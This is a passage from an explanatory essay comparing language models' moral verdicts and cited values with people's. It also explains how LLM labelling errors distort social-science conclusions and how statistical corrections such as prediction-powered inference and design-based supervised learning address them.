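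To build a common list of values for comparing the reasons, the researchers ran every human and model explanation through Value Kaleidoscope, a language model that names the values in a text. It produced 3,783 different expressions, many of them too specific to count, such as "emotional well-being of Michael". A clustering program sorted these into 73 groups by meaning, but the groups overlapped heavily. GPT-4o mini then named and tidied the groups, and five research assistants merged similar ones and moved expressions that didn't fit. Four of the five arrived at the same 60 values.

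Their agreement suggests that the list is sensible, but not that Value Kaleidoscope found the right values in each comment. The researchers don't report checking that separately. The published list also contains only 59 values and omits honesty, one of the most common values in the results.

### Where people disagree

Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had. For each dilemma, the researchers compared how often people and each model judged the conduct acceptable. If people did so 60% of the time and a model did so 95% of the time, the gap is 35 percentage points. The average gap was about 25 points for OpenAI's models, 28 for Anthropic's and over 30 for the others.

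Models came close to people when nearly all the commenters agreed. When the commenters were almost evenly split, the gap rose to about 34 points for OpenAI's models. In these cases, even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable", according to Russo and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

Much of this pattern would appear even if a model always sided with the majority. That model would be 5 points away from people who split 95 to 5, but 45 points away from people who split 55 to 45. Since the dataset has about equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of agreement, the model's average gap would be about 25 points, the same as for OpenAI's models. The results therefore show that models fail to reproduce the range of human verdicts, but not that they choose the less popular side in difficult cases.

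### Fewer values in models' explanations

Models and people mostly cited the same common values, but models relied on them much more. The table shows each value's share of all the values mentioned:

| Value | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Harmony | 5.9% | 3.8% |
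| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Each group's top ten combined | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Russo and colleagues also measured the variety of values within each dilemma, using normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v) / log 60

Here p(v) is the share of mentions that go to value v. H is 0 if every explanation cites the same value and 1 if all 60 are equally common. The paper doesn't print its formula, so this is the usual version. The average H was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. This is equivalent to people choosing evenly among about ten values and models among about seven, a smaller difference than the top-ten shares suggest.

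Some of the difference comes from comparing a crowd with a single model. About 32 different people explained their verdicts on each dilemma, while a model answered the same prompt repeatedly. One commenter who explained 32 verdicts might rely on a few favourite values too.

The extraction could also exaggerate the difference, because values are easier to identify in text written by models. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people and models for the moral of a story, then had GPT-4o label the answers with Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o found none of these values in 35.9% of the human morals, but in only 2.6% of the model-written ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelling the same morals, found none in 4.8% of the human morals and 0.1% of the model-written ones. If Value Kaleidoscope also has trouble identifying values in casual comments, it may assign them a wide range of unusual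 values and make people's reasons look more varied than they are.

Wu and Piper found that models overused values already common in people's answers, such as security and benevolence, and underused rarer ones such as power. This was true whichever model did the labelling. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) likewise reports that the value profiles of different models are more alike than those of any human population.

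A short explanation doesn't show every consideration a model can identify. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used dilemmas for which philosophers had listed what a good analysis should cover. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 71% of the philosophers' points when it analysed the dilemmas freely, but 89% when it was asked to write such a list. GPT-5.4 rose from 68% to 88%. The list task may be too easy to reveal much about moral ability, since the small Llama 3.2 3B also reached 81%. But the results show that what a model leaves out depends partly on what it was asked to write, and Russo and colleagues had asked for a "concise explanation".

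### What the 64.3% gain measures

Russo and colleagues tried to make models' answers more varied with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. It works in four steps:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in people's explanations.
2. Adjust these frequencies for the topic of the dilemma.
3. Draw a random profile for each answer, such as autonomy 0.5, honesty 0.3 and family 0.2.
4. Tell the model to judge the dilemma entirely according to that profile.

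The second step uses a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to 1. A setting called α controls how closely each topic's shares follow the overall frequencies.

With profiles, the average gap between people's and models' verdicts was 8 points, down from 22 in the best result without them. This 64.3% relative drop doesn't measure how many verdicts matched or how much closer models' values came to people's.

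The improvement is probably smaller on new material, because the value frequencies came from comments on the same dilemmas and 8 points was the best result from five settings of α. The other four gave gaps of 12 to 18 points. On 300 dilemmas that the researchers had not used to build the list of values, the gap fell from 24 to 11 points.

Random profiles might also help just by making a model's answers less uniform. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5, but tossing a coin for each verdict would do about as well there. Variation can't be the whole explanation, because coin tosses would do very badly on dilemmas where people agree, and profiles built from six broad moral foundations didn't improve on the earlier results at all. The specific values therefore seem to matter.

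The profiles also reduced the top ten values' share of mentions in models' explanations from 81.6% to 51.3%. This is weaker evidence of broader moral reasoning because the prompt told the models which values to use.

### When the verdict matches but the principle doesn't

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* tests more directly whether people and models give the same reasons, because both chose from the same list. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each of 500 items from ETHICS. For 300 of the items, they also selected reasons from fixed options, which included ten principles such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect. Seven models did the same.

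In one item, someone is asked, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and replies, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators labeled it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model labeled it morally wrong. Across all items about excuses, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often (38%), while the three strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

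The models' toll-booth answers may come more from how they interpreted the form than from a different moral view, since stealing a car is both wrong and irrelevant to the toll. It is harder to explain another item this way, in which someone who is supposed to walk the dog says they walked it yesterday. All the annotators called this excuse irrelevant, but several models called it morally wrong.

Annotators and models also differed in the principles they cited. When annotators cited a principle for an item about excuses, they most often chose promise-keeping (27% of the time). Models cited it much less often and cited harm, respect and justice more often. But on everyday wrongs, annotators cited harm more often than the three strongest models did, 41% to 35%.

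The researchers compared two raters' choices for the same item by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. If one rater chose harm and respect and the other chose harm and promise-keeping, the overlap is 1/3.

| Principles chosen for | Between annotators | Between the three strongest models | Between annotators and all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
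| Duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Models agreed with annotators only slightly less than annotators agreed with one another, so most of the mismatch on individual items is no greater than the usual difference between two people. Unlike people, however, the models all lean the same way, so using several of them would not restore the variety found among people.

### How models differ, and what combining them adds

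Sachdeva and van Nuenen's first study found larger differences between models. Seven models from 2022 to 2024, including GPT-4, Claude Haiku and Llama 2 7B, judged 10,826 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and explained their verdicts. Most models gave fairly consistent verdicts across repeated runs. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.89 for Claude Haiku and 0.85 for GPT-4, but only 0.37 for Llama 2. Different models agreed with each other much less. For example, alpha was 0.31 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 agreed most with the forum's verdicts, with an alpha of 0.34. Llama 2 answered YTA to 79% of the posts, compared with 17% on the forum.

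The models were more informative together. When more of them chose NTA, a larger share of commenters had chosen it too, and the same was true of YTA. But the researchers didn't test whether a majority vote would beat GPT-4 alone. Russo and colleagues did compare a group of models with its members, and found only a small benefit. The group's average gap from people was 22 points, compared with 23 for o1, the best single model. Groups have an advantage on this measure because models that disagree automatically produce a range of verdicts.

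Letting models debate is riskier than counting their separate votes, because the consensus may be the verdict of whichever model changes its mind less often. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, a second 2025 study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet discussed 1,000 divisive posts. Claude changed its first verdict on 28% of them and GPT-4.1 on 3%.

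The models also cited different principles. In the first study, they mentioned fairness more often and feelings less often than the forum's top comments did. Harm was the most common theme overall, but Google's PaLM 2 cited it less and obligations to family and friends more than the other models did. In the debates, GPT-4.1 put more weight on autonomy, personal boundaries and honesty, while Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash emphasised empathy and constructive dialogue.

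When two models in a debate agreed on a verdict, the overlap between their values was about 0.4 to 0.5, or roughly three values out of five. But a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled those values, and its labels overlapped with a person's by only 0.53. When it labelled the same explanation twice, the two sets of labels overlapped by 0.64. Two identical explanations could therefore appear to cite different values. The average differences between models are more trustworthy, because random labelling errors mostly cancel out over thousands of explanations.

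### Labelling other people's values

Value Kaleidoscope, itself a language model, found a much wider range of values in people's explanations than in models' explanations. These results therefore don't show that a model will find only a few values in other people's comments.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) offers some reassurance. It tested a model's labels for Schwartz's values on 4,503 Twitter/X posts, each labelled by at least four people. The model's typical error against the annotators' consensus was 1.45, compared with 1.74 for an individual annotator. But a labeller can score well on this measure by staying close to the average, and the overall figure doesn't show how well the model detects rare values.

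*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) gives results for each of Schwartz's ten values. Twenty models were asked to name the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 per value. The models gave the reference answer 68% of the time and had it in their top three 89% of the time. The task was hard for people too, since the two annotators for each text agreed 62% of the time.

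The models underreported universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. It was the main value in 10% of the texts but only 5.8% of the models' answers. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, which is concern for people close to you, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. A demand that everyone should have access to a treatment could therefore be labelled as kindness to patients. With 100 comments of each kind, these two errors alone would lead the models to count about 127 as benevolence and 73 as universalism.

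We would expect this if models replaced less common values with familiar ones, but it doesn't prove that their own preferences are the cause. The annotators had definitions and examples, while the models had only the names of the values. Two models had also chosen the reference labels, although at least one annotator agreed with 95% of those labels.

As with motives, the risk is probably greatest when the comment leaves the value unstated. "Half of it was his anyway", in the comment about the guitar, could be about property, fairness or respect. A model that writes "respect" in its own explanations might choose it here too, and the label would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only that comment. Letting the model record more than one value would reduce this risk.

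Researchers also can't assume that two models will make the same mistakes. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma 4 26B, the most accurate model in the test, made most of the common errors much less often.

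## How labelling errors change research conclusions, and how to correct them

Researchers usually label comments to compare two forums, two years or two kinds of commenter. In such comparisons, the number of mistakes a model makes can matter less than how those mistakes are distributed between the groups.

Suppose 20% of comments mention harm on both a gardening forum and a gaming forum, and a model finds 90% of those comments on each. It wrongly flags 5% of the other comments on the gardening forum and 15% on the gaming forum, where people joke about killing each other.

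| Share of all comments | Gardening | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm | 20% | 20% |
| Rightly flagged | 18% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged | 4% | 12% |
| Flagged in total | 22% | 30% |

A researcher who trusted the labels would report that gamers talk about harm more often than gardeners do, by 8 percentage points. With 10,000 comments from each forum, the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated so that it should contain the true value in 95% of studies) would run from about 7 to 9 points. Labelling more comments would narrow the interval, but it would still be centred on the wrong value.

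If the model had the same error rates on both forums, it couldn't create a difference on average, but it would shrink a real one. The observed difference would be the true difference multiplied by the gap between the true positive rate (recall) and the false positive rate. Suppose 30% of one forum's comments and 20% of the other's really mention harm. A model with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% would flag 34% and 26%, reducing the difference from 10 points to 8.

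More accurate labels can therefore be more misleading. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates three annotators who label the outcomes of a treatment with a true effect of 1.0. The least accurate annotator makes random errors, which lower the estimated effect to 0.62. The other two make systematic errors, which distort the estimate more. Errors can distort a comparison between groups even when they average to zero. If a model scores a feature 2 points too high in one group and 2 points too low in the other, the estimated difference between the groups is wrong by 4 points.

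This happens with real comments too. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments that crowdworkers had already rated for toxicity. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related form such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%.

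Haiku's labels show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply in a thread, while the crowd's labels show a slight fall of 0.12 points. The false rise occurs largely because people address each other more often deep in a thread, and Haiku is more likely to label comments toxic when they address someone. Changing "you" to "they" in a sample of the comments removed two-thirds of the false rise. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made the rise steeper.

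Haiku also over-flagged "you" on Reddit, a bias that could make comments addressed to the poster on r/AmItheAsshole look more hostile than comments about the other side of the dispute. Similarly, a model whose labels change in response to a political party's name would distort a comparison of parties.

### How often models lead to the wrong conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion in *Large Language Model Hacking*. The "hacking" in the title comes from "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, or one that would be unlikely if there were no real effect.

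The researchers took 37 labelling tasks, on topics including hate speech, politeness and political ideology, from 21 datasets. They had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task and 199 in all. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and 16 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They produced 13 million labels.

With these labels, the researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran the same regression on the human labels and on each set of model labels. They counted the conclusion from the model's labels as wrong in three cases:

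- false positive: only the model's labels show a significant difference
- missed effect: only the human labels show one
- reversed effect: both show one, but in opposite directions

The overall risk is half the sum of the three rates. The false positive rate covers hypotheses where the human labels show no significant difference, and the other two rates cover hypotheses where the human labels show one, so the formula gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight.

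| Labeller | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest, which were barely better than random labels. Even GPT-4o produced false positives at about five times the 5% rate that a significance test is meant to allow. When its labels did show a real effect in the right direction, the estimated size was still off by about 40% on average.

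Some of these errors occur when results fall close to the threshold for statistical significance. If the human labels give a barely significant result and the model's labels give one just short of significance, the conclusion counts as wrong even though the two sets of labels may be almost identical. The risk of a false positive approached 70% close to the threshold, but error rates remained high well away from it.

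The researchers also left out texts on which annotators disagreed. Annotators often disagree about moral comments, so the risk could be different for those comments. Newer models may also do better.

### Choosing the set-up that gives the desired result

Researchers could usually get the result they wanted by choosing a particular combination of model and prompt. They could find a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, hide 98.1% of the real effects, and reverse 68.3% of them.

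These figures are less surprising given that each task had at least 90 combinations. If each combination independently had a 5% chance of producing a false positive, at least one of the 90 would do so 99% of the time. The risk still matters in practice, because trying many prompts is easy and a paper that reports only the last one looks normal. Even with only the seven best models, a false positive was possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses.

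Neither high accuracy nor careful prompting removed the risk of wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues fitted a regression to find what predicted them, but it explained only 15% of the variation. Of that explained variation, F1 accounted for 7.7%, the use of worked examples in the prompt for 0.1%, and the use of a more detailed prompt for 0.01%. Prompts may matter somewhat more than this suggests, since a better prompt can raise F1, which the regression counts separately.

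One task had a combination with an F1 of 0.93 and a risk of 50%. The way the researchers calculated F1 helps explain this. They averaged the scores for "yes" and "no", weighted by how common each answer was. Like accuracy, this measure can be high for a labeller that always answers "no". If 2% of comments express purity, that labeller gets an F1 of 0.97. It never finds a difference between groups, so it has no false positives but misses every real effect, which makes its risk exactly 50%.

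Registering the plan in advance doesn't fully prevent this, because researchers can try existing models before they register. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes committing to a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher fixes the prompt, settings and analysis, specifies which future models will qualify, and runs the study on the first one released.

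They tested this on two questions with known answers, including what share of peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. When a set-up produced a false finding with one model, it did not produce it with the next model in about 73% of cases. Waiting for the next model therefore protects against a lucky choice of prompt, but not against a bias that models share. All seven language models that Yue and Vance tested over-flagged "you", so waiting might not have helped in their case.

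### Correcting an overall rate

If researchers know a model's error rates, they can correct the share of comments it flags. The model flags some comments that have the feature and some that don't:

observed rate = true rate × true positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models:

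true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 flags fairness in 33.25% of a set of comments. Skorski and Landowska estimate that it misses 12.3% of the comments about fairness, a true positive rate of 87.7%, and wrongly flags 27.2% of the others. The corrected rate is (33.25 − 27.2) / (87.7 − 27.2) = 6.05 / 60.5, or 10%.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the false positive rate. It would be 13% if the false positive rate were 25%, and 6% if it were 30%. The correction can also give an impossible answer. If Claude flagged only 25% of the comments, less than its supposed false positive rate, the corrected rate would be −3.6%. The correction is also unstable when the true and false positive rates are close, because it divides by the difference between them.

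Estimating the error rates from a small sample therefore doesn't work well. If people labelled 200 random comments and 20 expressed fairness, the 95% interval for Claude's corrected rate would run from about 0% to 20%. The 200 human labels alone would give a narrower interval, about 6% to 14%. The correction is more useful when someone has already measured the error rates on many similar comments.

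But the comments have to be similar in how the model gets them wrong. Suppose the researcher comparing the gardening and gaming forums uses the average false positive rate of 10% for both:

| | Gardening | Gaming | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 22% | 30% | 8 points |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 15% | 25% | 10 points |
| Corrected with each forum's own error rates | 20% | 20% | none |

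Correcting with the average makes the false difference bigger, because the correction assumes that errors have shrunk a real difference and so enlarges any measured difference. In Yue and Vance's study, it raised Haiku's false increase in toxicity from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level of reply.

Researchers can't always check whether error rates measured on a test set hold for the rest of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a model that judged whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. The test set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, so the correction relies on what the paper calls "a plausible but untested assumption" that the error rates were the same for those pairs.

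### Combining model labels with a random human sample

Two newer methods don't require error rates from elsewhere. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the model's average over all the comments and subtract its average error on a random sample that people have also labelled:

estimate = model's average on all comments − (model's average on the sample − human average on the sample)

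Suppose Claude flags fairness in 33.25% of 10,000 comments. People label a random 500 of them and mark fairness in 11%. Claude flags 34% of the same 500, which is 23 points too many, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 33.25 − 23 = 10.25%.

The same calculation works for comparing groups if the researcher does it separately for each one. On average, human-labelled samples would show that the model's rate is 2 percentage points too high for the gardening forum and 10 points too high for the gaming forum. Subtracting these errors gives 20% for both.

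The 95% confidence interval for the estimate is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors / n + variance of the model's labels / N)

where n is the number of comments in the human sample and N is the number that only the model labelled. N is usually large, so the width depends mainly on how much the model's errors vary. If they vary more than the human labels themselves, the researcher would do better without the model.

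That is the case for fairness. With Claude's error rates and a true rate of 10%, the estimate has a margin of about ±4.1 points, compared with ±2.6 for the 500 human labels alone. An improved version, *PPI++* (2023), avoids this problem by adjusting how much the model counts:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (model's average on all comments − model's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the model's labels. The best value here is about 0.23, which gives a margin of ±2.4 points and makes Claude's 10,000 labels worth about 80 extra human labels. For harm on r/AmItheAsshole, the same number of model labels would be worth about 500 extra human labels if Claude's error rates for care hold there.

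Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, applies a similar correction to each comment. A statistical model first predicts the human label from the language model's label and any other useful information, such as the forum. The method then calculates a corrected label:

corrected label = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

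R is 1 if a person labelled the comment and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the researcher chooses the comment for human labelling. If the researcher chooses 500 of 10,000 comments at random, π is 0.05 for each comment.

Suppose a comment mentions harm, but its prediction is 0.3. If nobody labels it, its corrected label stays at 0.3. If someone does, the corrected label is 0.3 + 20 × 0.7 = 14.3. Neither value makes sense for a single comment, but the average over the random choice of whether to label it is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 14.3 = 1, which is the correct label. The average would be correct whatever the prediction was, so a biased language model makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

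Researchers can then use the corrected labels in an ordinary regression, for example to compare forums. The method splits the comments into groups and predicts each group's labels from the other groups, so that a comment's human label doesn't influence its own prediction. Researchers can also have people label a larger share of the comments from a small forum, as long as every comment has a known, nonzero chance of being chosen.

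Egami and colleagues show that even fairly accurate labels need correction. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, the uncorrected 95% interval contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common various labels were in 17 real datasets, using 100 human labels for each. For misinformation, the language model's labels were 78% accurate, but the rate calculated from them was off by 9 percentage points. The corrected estimates were right on average, with a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. For toxicity, where the model was only 57% accurate, adding its labels to the human ones reduced the typical error by just 0.1 points.

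Both methods need a random sample of comments labelled by humans, not just comments that the model flagged. Researchers also shouldn't use the same human labels to choose the prompt and to correct the results, because the model's errors would be smaller on those comments than on others. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* demonstrates two free software packages, ppi_py and dsl, that do the calculations.

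### Fewer false positives but more missed effects

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels to avoid wrong conclusions. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without any correction, left the false positive rate at 30% or more. Design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference both reduced it considerably. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) introduced confidence-driven inference in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* In this method, people label more of the comments that the model is likely to have labelled wrongly, and the analysis corrects for this uneven selection. With 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference reduced the false positive rate to about the intended 5%.

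The corrections also raised the rate of missed effects, by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. Uncorrected labels produce confidence intervals that are too narrow, so many differences look significant, including some real ones. Intervals that reflect the true uncertainty are wider and more often include zero, so the extra missed effects are not a fault in the corrections.

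Discarding the model's labels and using only human ones worked best on average. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk fell to about 20%. If that analysis reported a difference in 5% of the cases where none existed, it would still have missed or reversed 35% of the real effects. With only 100 human labels, the false positive rate was still around 10%, but many more real effects went undetected.

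This comparison probably favours human labels more than a study of millions of comments would. The datasets had at most about 10,000 texts, and 1,000 human labels could cover up to 70% of one, in which case model labels would add little information. The researchers also judged each conclusion against the human labels for the whole dataset, which included those same 1,000.

Baumann and colleagues recommend human labels alone or confidence-driven inference for claims of a new discovery, where a false positive does the most harm. They suggest the uncorrected mixture when missing a real effect would be worse, and give replication studies as an example. That example is hard to accept, because a method that finds an effect in 30% of cases where there is none would also appear to confirm many false discoveries. The mixture is better suited to a first search for patterns that people will check later.

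Researchers can reduce both kinds of error by collecting more human labels, and they can calculate beforehand how many they need. Suppose 20% of comments on one forum mention harm and 25% on another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a researcher needs about 1,090 human labels from each forum. Using PPI++ with a very large number of model labels as accurate as Claude's for care would reduce this to about 550 human labels per forum. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating this.

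It also helps to choose carefully which comments people label. A small random sample may include hardly any from the groups that matter most to the comparison. Yue and Vance's method selects more of the comments that strongly influence the result and whose human labels are hard to predict. In their tests, its confidence intervals were typically 25% narrower than those from design-based supervised learning. About 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the rise in toxicity shown by Haiku's labels, but even 8,000 weren't enough to distinguish the slight fall shown by the crowd's labels from no change.

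All these methods treat the human labels as correct, so they reproduce people's mistakes. In the fairness example, a sample labelled by one average annotator would still lead to an overestimate.
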